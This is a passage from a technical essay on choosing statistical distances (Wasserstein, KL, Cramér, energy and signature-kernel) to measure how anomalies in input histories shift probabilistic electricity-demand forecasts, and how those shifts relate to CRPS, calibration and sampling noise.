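Squaring shrinks small gaps more than large ones, so a small gap over a long range adds little to the Cramér distance. Widening a forecast produces this kind of gap. In pair B the CDFs never differ by more than 0.16, and the Cramér distance is 0.09, compared with 0.80 for W1. Resin and colleagues show analytically that for normal distributions, the Cramér distance gives differences in dispersion even less weight than W1 does. Collapsing the forecast to a single point at its centre, by contrast, produces a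 gap of up to one half and a Cramér distance of 0.23. The Cramér distance therefore distinguishes collapsing this forecast from doubling its spread, while W1 and W2 each give the same value for both changes.

For forecasts of several hours or several series at once, the energy distance generalises the Cramér distance. With X and X′ as independent draws from F, and Y and Y′ as independent draws from G, it is

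2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

In one dimension, the energy distance is twice the Cramér distance. If the forecast combines variables with different units, such as demand and temperature, the energy distance depends on the units used. Auricchio, Brigati and colleagues (2025) show in *From Kinetic Theory to AI* that energy and Wasserstein distances can both be modified to remove this dependence.

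### Three pairs, seven answers

| Distance | A: mean moved to 1 | B: standard deviation doubled | C: mean moved to 10 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 10.0 | none |
| KL(F‖G) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 50 | none |
| KL(G‖F) | 0.50 | 0.81 | 50 | none |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.11 | 0.09 | about 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Total variation | 0.38 | 0.32 | about 1 | 1 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.38 | 0.16 | about 1 | 1 |
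| Cramér | 0.27 | 0.09 | 8.9 | none |

From pair A to pair C, W1 grows by a factor of 10, KL by 100 and the Cramér distance by 33, but total variation reaches its limit after growing by a factor of only 2.6. The bounded distances saturate once the forecasts barely overlap. A move of four standard deviations already gives a total variation of 0.95, so moves of 10 and 100 standard deviations are practically indistinguishable. A large spike can easily push a sharp forecast that far, so a bad response and a disastrous one would get nearly the same score. The limit helps when averaging over many series, because it keeps any single series from dominating the average.

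Which of pairs A and B counts as the larger change also depends on the distance. KL(G‖F) is higher for B, but all the others are higher for A, and the Cramér distance is three times as high for A as for B. Switching distances could therefore reverse the ranking of two forecasters if one tends to move its forecast after a spike and the other tends to widen it.

### Kernels and whole paths

A kernel k(x, y) is a function that measures how similar two outcomes are. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses it to compare the similarity of draws within each forecast with the similarity of draws across the two:

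MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y).

When the kernel is minus the distance between outcomes, this is the energy distance. Another common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/2ℓ²), which is 1 for identical outcomes and close to 0 for outcomes much further apart than the width ℓ. The user has to choose the width, and it affects the result so much that a kernel distance is hard to interpret without knowing it. At a width of 1, the squared MMD is 0.18 for pair A, 0.09 for pair B and 1.15 for pair C, so it saturates much as total variation does. At a width of 10, the squared MMD for pair C is 79 times that for pair A.

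The main advantage of kernels is that x and y can be entire paths rather than single numbers. This matters because an anomaly may change how the hours relate to each other without changing the forecast for any one hour. Take a two-hour forecast in which each hour follows a standard normal distribution. Under F the two hours always have the same value, and under G they are independent. Every distance computed one hour at a time is zero. The energy distance between F and G over both hours together is 0.12, compared with 0.77 between F and a copy of F shifted up by 1 in both hours. So the energy distance responds only weakly, even when the hours go from identical to independent.

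*Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (Dodson and Dutta, 2025) evaluates weather forecasts with a kernel designed for paths. The kernel describes each path by its signature, an infinite list of integrals along the path. The first entries are the total changes from start to end, the next ones correspond to areas, and later ones describe more complicated dependence on the order of events. Suppose hourly demand in megawatts goes 50, 60, 60 in one path and 50, 50, 60 in another. Both rise by 10 megawatts, but the area between the path and its starting level is 15 megawatt-hours for the first path and 5 for the second, so their signatures differ. The signature kernel is the inner product of two signatures, and a computer can find it by solving a differential equation, without listing the entries.

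By itself, a signature doesn't depend on the level of a path or on how quickly the path runs through its values. This would be a serious flaw for studying anomalies, because if a miscalibrated meter added 10 megawatts to every hour of the forecast, the signatures wouldn't change. Dodson and Dutta therefore add a starting point at zero to every path, which makes the signature depend on the level. They also include time as an extra coordinate, without which the two example paths would have identical signatures.

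In *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting*, Redhead, Lee and colleagues (2026) combine the signature kernel with MMD. They simulated several correlated series and scored forecasts from which they had removed some of the correlations, scaling the scores so that the correct forecast got 1.

| Score | Correlation over time removed | Correlation between series removed |
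|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| Energy score | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.01 |
| Signature-kernel MMD | 1.06 ± 0.06 | 1.08 ± 0.05 |
| Gaussian-kernel MMD | 1.33 ± 0.33 | 1.33 ± 0.33 |

The signature kernel penalised the broken forecasts on average, but by little more than the standard deviation across five random seeds. This test doesn't show that it is better than an ordinary Gaussian kernel. The theoretical argument for signatures is so far stronger than the evidence from this experiment.

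Redhead and colleagues compare forecasts with the truth, but their formula works for any two sets of paths, including F and G. They standardise the scale of paths before computing signatures to keep the calculation numerically stable. To measure a forecast shift, one would need to use the same scaling constants for both sets, because scaling each by its own mean and standard deviation would erase much of the change.

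### When one path in a hundred goes wild

Suppose an anomaly moves a share e of the forecast's probability up by a distance D and leaves the rest unchanged. The CDFs don't cross, so W1 equals the change in the mean, which is eD. Total variation is e however large D is, provided the moved probability lands where the clean forecast had none.

Forecasters that return sampled paths, such as Chronos, can easily produce this situation. Suppose a spike in the input raises one of 100 sampled paths by 1,000 megawatts in the hour of interest and leaves the other 99 unchanged. W1 is then 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 megawatts, more than the 6 megawatts in the original substation example, where the whole distribution changed. W2 is about 100 megawatts. Total variation and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance are both 0.01, and the Cramér distance is 0.01² × 1,000 = 0.1 megawatts.

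KL divergence can differ greatly between its two directions. Suppose F is a standard normal forecast, and G is the same forecast with 1% of its probability moved up by 10 standard deviations, keeping its shape. KL(F‖G) is 0.01, because G still gives almost as much probability to the outcomes F predicts. KL(G‖F) is 0.44, because G gives 1% probability to outcomes that were almost impossible under F.

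W1's sensitivity to the extreme path is useful if that path could really occur. For an operator who pays $100 for each extra megawatt, the predicted cost could rise by up to $1,000, and W1 correctly reflects this. If the path is an artefact of sampling, W1 is too sensitive because it mostly measures the artefact.

One response is to let the comparison ignore a small share of the probability. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, define an outlier-robust Wasserstein distance as

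W_p^ε(F, G) = inf { W_p(F′, G) : the total variation between F′ and F is at most ε }.

To trim W1, one first rearranges a share ε of F in whatever way most reduces the distance, then counts only the remaining transport. Rearranging G instead gives the same answer. With ε = 0.01, the distance in the example of 100 paths falls from 10 megawatts to zero. Trimming removes little of the distance when the whole forecast changes, as in pair A, where the same ε lowers W1 only from 1.00 to 0.94.

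However, the robust distance is exactly zero for any change with a total variation of at most ε, including changes that matter. Suppose the spike was a true reading from the start of a cold snap, and the forecaster rightly gave a 1% probability to an extreme surge in demand. The trimming that removes the effect of an artefact would also remove this warning, and no choice of ε would separate the two cases. Nietert and colleagues designed the distance for learning from data in which an adversary may have replaced a share ε of the samples, so they have a good reason to discount that share. An extreme path in G is part of the forecast, not a corrupted record of it, so discounting it requires a separate reason to think it meaningless. It seems safer to report W1 both with and without trimming, since a large difference between them shows that a few rare paths account for most of the shift.

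Redhead and colleagues, by contrast, want to measure only the tails. They give each path a weight between 0 and 1 according to how relevant it is, for example because its total load is extreme, and move the remaining probability to a single average path. The signature-kernel distance between the resulting distributions then depends mainly on the relevant paths. In electricity data from tropical storms, this metric's ranking of forecasting models had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from a direct test of event prediction, compared with 0.23 for CRPS. For thunderstorms, the ordinary quantile score did better, at 0.62 compared with 0.52 for the signature-kernel metric.

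This censored metric misses differences in the middle of the distribution, and Redhead and colleagues recommend using it alongside an uncensored one. It also has nothing to measure when no paths are extreme enough. On ETTh1, a standard dataset of readings from an electricity transformer, four of the six models scored 0.0000 on the load-based version, probably because often none of the true paths were extreme enough. A forecast shift would likewise be zero if neither F nor G contained any relevant paths.

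### Choosing a distance

| What the user wants to know | Suitable distance | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| How much could an expected cost change, if the cost rises steadily with demand? | W1 | A few extreme paths can dominate it |
| How much could the probability of crossing a threshold change? | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | It doesn't show how far beyond the threshold demand might go |
| How much could the probability of any event change, such as demand staying within a band? | Total variation | It saturates once the forecasts barely overlap |
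| Has the forecast stopped covering outcomes that were likely before? | KL(F‖G) | It can be infinite |
| How large is the change across many series with different units? | Jensen–Shannon or total variation | Neither shows how far the forecast moved |
| How large is the change on the scale that CRPS uses? | Cramér | It gives little weight to widening |
| Has the relation between hours or between series changed? | Energy or signature-kernel distance on whole paths | The energy distance responds weakly, and signature values are hard to interpret |
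| Has the bulk of the forecast moved? | Outlier-robust W1 | It can miss real changes in the tails |
| Have the extreme paths changed? | Censored signature-kernel distance | It ignores ordinary conditions |

When nobody knows who will use the forecast, W1 together with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is a reasonable default. Both are computed from the same two CDFs, and together they bound the change in a user's expected loss, whether that loss rises steadily or jumps. The split of W1 into shift and dispersion is still worth reporting as well.

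## How a change in the forecast relates to a change in its error

The distances so far compare two forecasts. Most robustness studies instead compare forecasts with outcomes to measure how much an anomaly in the history raises the error. W1 limits how much the CRPS can change, whatever the outcome. If the clean forecast matches the true distribution of the outcome, the expected rise in CRPS equals the Cramér distance.

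### Ratios of errors

Relative CRPS is a forecaster's CRPS on anomalous inputs divided by its CRPS on clean ones, so a value of 1 means the anomaly did not change the CRPS. *t0* (2026), a technical report on a foundation model of that name, uses it to compare a model's forecasts from partly masked histories with its forecasts from complete ones. In the substation example, relative CRPS is 3.00/0.78 = 3.86 if demand turns out to be 51 megawatts, and 0.29 if it turns out to be 60.

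Normalized deviation makes the errors of large and small series comparable. It divides the summed absolute error of a point forecast ŷ by the summed size of the outcomes:

ND = Σ |y_t − ŷ_t| / Σ |y_t|.

Many benchmarks scale CRPS in the same way. The *t0* report, for example, sums the quantile penalty over all series and hours at each of nine levels, divides each sum by the summed absolute outcomes, and averages the results. At the median level, the ratio is the normalized deviation. Dividing by the outcomes can mislead when an anomaly also changes future outcomes. If demand falls from 50 to 25 megawatts, an error that stays at 2 megawatts rises from 4% to 8% of demand.

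Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, introduced Relative Error Deviation, or RED, to measure the effect of deliberate attacks. For an attack that simply tries to do damage,

RED = (E_anomalous − E_clean) / (E_clean + ε),

where E is any error measure and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from ε, this is the ratio of the errors minus 1. Zhang and colleagues warn that RED can exaggerate an attack's effect when the clean error is very low, so they also plot the absolute error. Suppose an anomaly raises one forecaster's CRPS from 0.1 to 0.5 and another's from 2 to 4. The first has a RED of 4 and the second a RED of 1, although the second is eight times less accurate on the anomalous input. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, a benchmark of sensor and system faults, report the absolute rise next to a ratio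 to check for this problem.

Even the absolute rise can favour the less accurate model. *EIDOS* (2026), which presents another foundation model, reports scaled CRPS after adding impulse noise to the inputs with a probability of 0.1. Chronos-2's score rose from 0.481 to 0.635, and EIDOS's from 0.547 to 0.679. EIDOS had the smaller ratio (1.24 against 1.32) and the smaller rise (0.132 against 0.154), but Chronos-2 was more accurate both with and without noise. At a noise probability of 0.2, EIDOS was more accurate (0.925 against 0.986). If one treats these scores as simple averages, an operator should prefer EIDOS only if about half or more of the histories are that noisy. Choosing between the models therefore requires each model's errors with and without noise, which a ratio does not provide.

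### Loss of calibration

An anomaly can also make a forecaster's stated probabilities less reliable. The probabilistic calibration error (PCE) is the absolute difference between a quantile's level and the share of outcomes that fall below the forecast quantile, averaged over the levels. With levels from 0.1 to 0.9, it lies between 0 and 0.5. Loss of calibration is the PCE on anomalous inputs minus the PCE on clean ones. Interval coverage is also useful to report, because PCE doesn't show whether forecasts have become too narrow or too wide. If an anomaly halves the standard deviation of a normal forecast that was previously correct, the 80% interval covers only 48% of outcomes.

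*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline for calibration before any anomaly. Adler and colleagues tested five foundation models on six datasets, and PCE was close to or below 0.05 on every dataset except monthly patent counts. The models were generally better calibrated than ARIMA, a classical statistical method, and N-BEATS, an older neural network. They left the effect of distribution shift for future work.

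*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) covers 14 models and 55 dataset configurations. Its basic figures are similar to the earlier ones, with a PCE of about 0.05 for TiRex and Chronos-Bolt. But this figure pools all forecast steps, so forecasts that are too high at one step can offset those that are too low at another. Computing PCE separately for each step raised it by 40% on average. A stricter measure, which also compares only forecasts with similar predicted values, gave 0.116 for TiRex. When Moirai-Small predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted traffic congestion, 29% of speeds exceeded its 90% quantile. Sundial was the worst-calibrated model overall. Its 80% interval covered only 40% of outcomes, fewer than in the example of the halved standard deviation.

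These hidden errors matter for anomalies because a spike often pushes a forecast towards unusually high or low values, where the model may already have been badly calibrated. A fairer baseline would be clean hours with similar predicted values. A standard method for correcting the probabilities afterwards, which learns one new set of quantile levels from earlier forecasts, reduced the pooled error by 37% but left the part that depends on the predicted value almost unchanged.

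Calibration also depends on how far ahead a model forecasts. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, tested models on traffic counts recorded every second. TimesFM and Moirai were almost perfectly calibrated ten seconds ahead, but over a half-hour horizon their 80% intervals missed about 93% and 76% of the outcomes. The miss rates of Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed within 6 percentage points of the correct 20% at every horizon. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) adds that intervals with the right average coverage can still be unreliable in particular stretches of a series.

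A fault can improve the calibration of a model that is already overconfident. If a missing block widened Sundial's intervals, they would probably cover more outcomes, even though the model had less information.

### W1 limits the change in CRPS for every outcome

For any outcome y,

|CRPS(G, y) − CRPS(F, y)| ≤ 2 W1(F, G).

Dombry and Zaoui (2024), in *Distributional regression*, give a short proof. Let H be the outcome's step function, 1{x ≥ y}. The difference between the two scores is the integral of

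(G − H)² − (F − H)² = (G − F)(G + F − 2H).

F, G and H all lie between 0 and 1, so the second factor has absolute value at most 2. The integral is therefore at most twice W1, which equals ∫ |G − F| dx.

*Statistical Error Bounds for Generative Solvers of Chaotic PDEs* (2026) obtains the same bound from the sample form of CRPS, which makes the source of the factor of 2 clearer. The first term is the average distance from a draw to the outcome, and changing the forecast can change it by at most W1. The second term is half the average distance between two draws. Both draws change, so that distance can change by at most 2 W1, and half of it by at most W1. The error can therefore change by at most 2 W1, or by at most W1 for a single-number forecast, whose second term is always zero.

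No factor smaller than 2 would work in general. Suppose the clean forecast gives 99% probability to 50 megawatts and 1% to a surge to 1,050, and an anomaly removes the surge from the forecast. W1 is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 megawatts. If the surge then happens, CRPS rises from 0.99² × 1,000 = 980.1 to 1,000, which is an increase of 1.99 times W1. With a surge probability of e, the ratio is 2 − e, which approaches 2 as e approaches 0. If the surge doesn't happen, removing it lowers CRPS by only 0.1, but the bound has to hold in both cases.

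The W1 distance between the substation forecasts is 6 megawatts, so their CRPS scores can differ by at most 12. The spike raises CRPS by 4.22 if the outcome is 48 megawatts or less and lowers it by 7.78 if the outcome is 62 or more. Between those outcomes, the change in CRPS falls steadily from 4.22 to -7.78.

An operator can use the bound before the outcome is known. If a change of 1 megawatt in CRPS wouldn't matter, neither does an anomaly that moves the forecast by a W1 of less than 0.5 megawatts. The bound also holds for averages over many hours. Relative CRPS, however, can be as high as 1 + 2 W1/CRPS(F, y), which is large when the clean error is small. The log score, which is minus the logarithm of the density a forecast gives to the outcome, has no such bound. Moving a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 0.01 from a mean of 0 to a mean of 0.1 gives a W1 of only 0.1, but if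 the outcome is 0, the log score rises by 50.

### When the clean forecast is correct

If the clean forecast F is the true distribution of the outcome, the expected rise in CRPS equals the Cramér distance between F and G.

To see why, fix a value x. The step function at x is 1 with probability F(x) and 0 otherwise, so its average squared difference from G(x) is

F(x)(1 − F(x)) + (G(x) − F(x))².

Let F be the original forecast and G the forecast made from the anomalous inputs. If the outcome y follows F, the expected squared difference between G(x) and the step function 1{y ≤ x} is F(x)(1 − F(x)) + (G(x) − F(x))². The first term is the variance of the step function, which no forecast can avoid. Integrating both terms over x gives the expected CRPS of G. The expected CRPS of F contains only the first term, so changing the forecast from F to G raises the expected CRPS by ∫ (G(x) − F(x))² dx.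 The log score is the negative log of the forecast density at y. If F and G have densities f and g, its expected rise is the average of log f(y) − log g(y) under F, which is KL(F‖G).

If F is true in the substation example, demand is equally likely to be 48, 50 or 52 megawatts.

| Outcome (MW) | CRPS of F | CRPS of G | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1.11 | 5.33 | 4.22 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 3.33 | 2.89 |
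| 52 | 1.11 | 2.67 | 1.56 |
| Average | 0.89 | 3.78 | 2.89 |

The average rise in CRPS, 2.89, is exactly the Cramér distance between the two forecasts. The expected rise in the log score is infinite, as is KL(F‖G). The average CRPS is 4.25 times as high with the spike, but the three separate ratios average 4.9 because the ratio is largest where the clean error is smallest, so it's better to average the errors before dividing.

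The gap between the two CDFs is never larger than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, so the Cramér distance is at most that distance times W1. Here the product is 2/3 × 6 = 4 megawatts. The two recommended default distances therefore also give an upper limit on the expected rise in CRPS, and this limit is never higher than W1.

For a trained model, F is never exactly true, as the calibration results show. If outcomes follow some other distribution P, the expected change in CRPS is

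∫ (G − F)² dx + 2 ∫ (G − F)(F − P) dx.

The first term is still the Cramér distance. The second depends on how the anomaly's effect relates to the forecast's existing error, and is negative when the anomaly moves the forecast towards the truth. If every clean forecast is a normal distribution centred 0.5 megawatts too low, an anomaly that moves it up by 1 megawatt leaves the expected CRPS unchanged, and a smaller upward move improves it. A fault in the input can therefore improve the average score, so a lower error on anomalous inputs doesn't show that the forecaster handled the anomaly well. The general reason, given in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011), is that expected CRPS is the same for any two forecasts whose CDFs have equal integrated squared errors from the truth.

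### Proper divergences, and why W1 isn't one

The Cramér distance and KL are each the expected score of a forecast minus the expected score of the truth, under different scoring rules. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, call such differences score divergences and prove that they are proper whenever the scoring rule is. A divergence is proper for k outcomes if, when the outcomes are drawn from a distribution P, no forecast has a smaller expected divergence from them than P itself.

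W1 fails this test because it can give an overconfident forecast a better average score than the true one. The W1 from a forecast to a single outcome is the average distance between the outcome and a draw from the forecast. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average W1 is then 1/3 for the true, uniform forecast, but only 1/4 for a forecast that puts all its probability on 1/2. The second term in the sample form of CRPS lowers the uniform forecast's score to 1/6 and leaves the other at 1/4, so the true forecast scores better.

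Using more outcomes reduces this problem only slowly. In simulations with up to 25 outcomes, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found that forecasts consisting of k evenly spaced values still had a smaller expected W1 than the true distribution. They also show that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance isn't proper, although both distances become proper in the limit of infinitely many outcomes.

Training a model with W1 can have the same effect. Suppose demand exceeds a contract in 60% of hours, and a model learns θ, its forecast probability of an excess, by minimising W1 to one outcome at a time. The expected distance is 0.6(1 − θ) + 0.4θ, which is smallest at θ = 1, so the model learns to predict with certainty that demand will exceed the contract. Bellemare and colleagues prove that for any sample size there are random outcomes for which this kind of training favours a forecast with no uncertainty.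 Training with the Cramér distance doesn't have this bias.

W1 can still measure forecast shift, because propriety concerns comparisons between a forecast and a few outcomes, whereas F and G are both forecasts. But W1 shouldn't replace CRPS when outcomes are available.

### Moved or not, worse or not

The bound ensures that a small shift in the forecast causes only a small change in error for the same outcome, but a large shift can leave the error unchanged. For example, let F and G be normal distributions with variance 1 and means −1 and 1, and let the outcome be 0. The W1 distance between F and G is 2, but the outcome is equally far from both means, so by symmetry both forecasts have the same CRPS, 0.60.

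The qualification "for the same outcome" matters for input-output anomalies, such as a new factory that adds a constant 10 megawatts to the substation's demand. The clean history excludes the factory and gives a forecast of 48, 50 or 52 megawatts. Demand would have been 51 megawatts without the factory and is 61 with it.

| | Error rose | Error didn't rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast moved** | A false reading of 400 MW raises the forecast. Demand is 51, and CRPS goes from 0.78 to 3.00. | The factory joins, and the forecast rises by 10 MW. Demand is 61, and CRPS stays at 0.78. |
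| **Forecast didn't move** | The factory joins, but the forecaster treats the higher readings as a fault. Demand is 61, and CRPS goes from 0.78 to 10.11. | The forecaster disregards the false reading. Demand is 51, and CRPS stays at 0.78. |

When the factory joins, a good forecaster has a W1 of 10 megawatts and a bad one has a W1 of zero, so ranking forecasters by how little they move would put the bad one first. The bad forecaster's error rises despite the zero shift only because demand itself changed. Against the actual demand of 61 megawatts, its CRPS is 10.11 with or without the anomaly in its history, as the bound requires. The good forecaster's CRPS falls from 10.11 without the anomaly to 0.78 with it, which measures what it gained by responding. A pure input fault doesn't change the outcome, so a forecast that hasn't moved can't have got worse.

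Sometimes a forecast changes without getting worse only because of luck, as when an unexpected cold front follows a false reading. We can't distinguish luck from a good response by looking at a single hour.

Ratios of errors don't reveal that a forecaster ignores its input, as the climatological forecaster of Gneiting and colleagues does. After any input fault, its relative CRPS is 1 and its RED is 0. Calibration doesn't reveal it either, as Adler and colleagues and the *t0* report both warn. Only the level of its error does, with a CRPS of 0.80 compared with 0.56 for the forecaster that uses the current state. If a fault raised the better forecaster's CRPS from 0.56 to 0.75, its relative CRPS would be 1.34, but it would still be more accurate than the climatological forecaster.

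In *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that foundation models gave almost flat predictions of the hourly returns of 1,000 US stocks, but not of their trading volumes. Some flatness is appropriate when the history contains little information. If the history explains 1% of the variance in returns, the best possible point forecasts have a tenth of the returns' standard deviation. Wan and colleagues didn't insert anomalies, but if an anomaly in such a series barely changed the forecast, that would be weak evidence of robustness, because the model hardly responds to anything. One check is to measure W1 between forecasts from two ordinary histories that should lead to different futures, such as a Friday and a Saturday. If that distance is also near zero, the forecaster is probably just insensitive.

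### Does anything matter besides the error?

The forecast shift is worth measuring as well as the change in error, because the change in error can be measured only when useful outcomes are available. An anomaly that moves a forecast without making it worse usually does no harm, since people use forecasts to prepare for outcomes. But changing plans can itself be harmful, and forecasts with similar errors can differ in how much they change. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) simulates two forecasters with nearly equal CRPS but very different W1 between successive forecasts.

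Outcomes often arrive too late to inform a decision. An operator who has to buy power now for tomorrow can compare F and G today, but can't yet compute either forecast's error. An attacker doesn't know the outcome either, so Zhang and colleagues' attacks search for the input change that moves the prediction furthest from the clean one. The search therefore maximises a kind of forecast shift, even though they report the results as errors.

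Each outcome is a single draw, so an altered forecast can score better by chance even when the original forecast F is true. Suppose F is a standard normal distribution and the anomaly moves its mean to 1. The altered forecast scores better whenever the outcome is above 0.5, which happens 31% of the time. If the mean moves by only 0.2, the altered forecast scores better 46% of the time, and it takes roughly 400 independent outcomes for the expected rise in CRPS to reach twice its standard error. Measuring the forecast shift of 0.2 requires no outcomes. There may never be enough real sensor faults of one kind to compare errors.

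Experimenters can get around the shortage by inserting faults into recorded data, where the outcomes are known. This works well for anomalies that affect only the input, such as false readings, but is harder to justify when the inserted anomaly represents a real event. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) objects that robustness tests change the observed values but not the process that generates them, which leaves it unclear what the change means. If someone adds a surge to last year's demand history to imitate a cold snap, the demand recorded afterwards still comes from a year without that cold snap.

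Some faults in the TS-Fault benchmark represent a lasting change in how the system behaves, including one in which a drifting sensor shifts the true state of downstream equipment. Yet the benchmark scores every forecast against the original, undisturbed future. This isolates the effect of the corrupted history, as its designers intended, but a model that correctly recognised a lasting change and adjusted its forecast would get a worse score. Zhao and colleagues report that all the catastrophic failures in their tests came from this group of faults. Part of the error in those failures could be a reasonable response to the history the models received.

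For an artificial event of this kind, the forecast shift is still well defined, but the error is not, because there is no valid outcome to compare the forecast with. Judging whether the forecast should have changed then requires other evidence, such as how demand behaved after real cold snaps.

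## Computing the distances from samples, quantiles and whole paths

The earlier example forecasts consisted of three values or followed a normal curve, so the distances could be calculated exactly. A real forecaster returns sampled paths or a short list of quantiles, and the distance computed from these can be well above or below the true distance.

### Sort, pair and average

Suppose a forecaster returns 100 draws from F and 100 from G for the same hour. W1 between the two sets takes three steps:

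1. Sort each set from lowest to highest.
2. Pair the lowest draw of one set with the lowest of the other, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on.
3. Average the 100 absolute gaps.

For W2, take the square root of the average squared gap between paired draws. *One-Dimensional Empirical Measures, Order Statistics, and Kantorovich Transport Distances* (Bobkov and Ledoux, 2020) proves that this is the exact distance between the two sets, because splitting a draw between several partners never lowers the average squared gap. If the sets differ in size, W1 is the area between their step-shaped CDFs.

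### Why the result is never zero

The two sets are only samples of F and G. Even if the anomaly has no effect, so that G equals F, the draws differ by chance and every gap adds to the average.

The size of this noise floor follows from the area formula. At any value x, the share of draws below x differs between two sets of n by a random amount with mean zero and variance 2F(x)(1 − F(x))/n. For large n this difference is nearly normal, so its average absolute value is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Integrating over x gives

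expected W1 ≈ (2/√(πn)) ∫ √(F(x)(1 − F(x))) dx.

For a standard normal forecast the integral is 1.61, so two sets of 100 draws from it have an expected W1 of 0.18. For any normal forecast with standard deviation σ, the floor is about 1.82σ/√n with n draws per set, which gives 0.058σ for 1,000 draws and 0.018σ for 10,000.

Averaging over many series doesn't remove the floor, because chance differences between samples always increase W1. If a spike in each of 1,000 series didn't change a model's forecasts at all, the average W1 would still be 0.18σ with 100 draws per forecast.

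Subtracting the floor doesn't correct the estimate either, because the bias shrinks as the shift grows. If the anomaly shifts a standard normal forecast by 0.1, the expected estimate from 100 draws is about 0.20, and subtracting the floor of 0.18 leaves only 0.02. If it shifts the forecast by 1, nearly all the gaps between sorted draws have the same sign, so chance differences cancel and the expected estimate is about 1.00, which subtracting the floor would reduce to 0.82.

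The floor is much higher for W2 when a forecast has separate peaks. Suppose F gives equal probability to 50 and 60 megawatts. Two sets of 100 draws will typically contain slightly different numbers of 60s, and the surplus probability has to move 10 megawatts. The expected W1 is about 0.56 megawatts, but W2 averages about 2.2. Bobkov and Ledoux prove that the W2 floor shrinks no faster than n^(−1/4) with such a gap, so halving it takes 16 times as many draws instead of four times as many.

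### Telling a real shift from noise

The most direct way to find the floor is to run the clean input twice with different random seeds and compute W1 between the two results. Repeating this a few hundred times gives the distances that chance alone produces, and a shift above their 95th percentile is unlikely to be noise. If a forecaster returns quantiles or parameters without sampling, the two runs should be identical and the floor is zero.

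If rerunning the model takes a lot of compute, a permutation test can use only the draws already made. The test pools the 200 draws, splits them at random into two sets of 100, computes W1 between the sets, and repeats. The p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the original. Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, call the Wasserstein distance between two samples a sensible statistic for testing whether their distributions are equal. For multi-hour forecasts, the shuffling has to keep each path whole, because the hours within a path aren't independent.

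A low p-value is weak evidence of a problem, because almost any change in a neural network's input changes its output a little. With enough draws, the test will detect a difference for nearly every anomaly. It only checks whether the distance is above the noise, so W1 itself is still needed to judge whether the shift is large.

Common random numbers can remove most of the noise. If the forecaster uses its quantile function to turn a random number u between 0 and 1 into a draw, one can use the same 100 values of u for both forecasts. Each gap is then |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)|, which is always zero when F and G are equal. In pair A, where the mean moves by 1, the estimate is exactly 1 with any number of draws. Independent draws would give 1.00 with a standard error of 0.14.

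Sharing a seed is less effective with models that sample one hour at a time, because the two paths can diverge after a single different draw. The average gap between same-seed draws is still useful because, as Panaretos and Zemel note, any way of pairing draws from the two distributions gives an upper bound on the distance. Sorting the draws before pairing them can only tighten the estimate, and its average is still at least the true W1.

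The floor is easier to remove from the Cramér distance. The sample version averages distances between pairs of draws, and the floor comes from including each draw's zero distance to itself. With 100 draws from each of two identical standard normal forecasts, including these zeros gives an average Cramér distance of 0.011. Leaving them out makes the average zero, although individual estimates can then be negative.

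### The same bias in training

The noise floor is a more serious problem when someone uses a sampled distance to train a forecaster. Suppose a team penalizes the W1 distance between draws from the clean and altered forecasts to try to make the model ignore spikes. Since the floor is proportional to σ, the model can reduce the penalty by narrowing both forecasts, even if they are already identical.

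Bellemare and colleagues prove a related result for training against sampled outcomes. For any number of samples, there are two yes-or-no distributions for which the average gradient computed from samples differs from the true gradient by at least 0.27, when the true gradient has size 1. In one of their simulations, a model trained on one sample at a time ended further from the target in true W1 than one that minimised KL.

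Another solution, besides switching to the Cramér distance, is to avoid sampling. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* trains a network that outputs a whole quantile function, so the training loss can directly penalise the gap between two such functions. *DistDF* trains forecasters by minimising a Wasserstein discrepancy between joint distributions. It has to estimate that discrepancy from finite data, so it would be worth checking the estimate for bias.

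### What nine deciles hide

For forecasts given as quantiles, the distance is the average absolute gap between matching quantiles. The simulations in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* use 100 evenly spaced levels, from 0.005 to 0.995, computed from 10,000 draws. That many levels is ample for most purposes, but many foundation models return only nine deciles.

Nine deciles are enough when a forecast shifts without changing shape, but when the forecast widens, they miss the outer quantiles, which move most. In pair B, where the standard deviation doubles, the true W1 is 0.80, and three reasonable estimates from the deciles are all too low. The plain average of the nine gaps is 0.64. Giving each gap a weight of 0.1, which ignores the outermost 5% on each side, gives 0.58. Interpolating linearly between the deciles and holding the gap constant beyond them gives 0.71.

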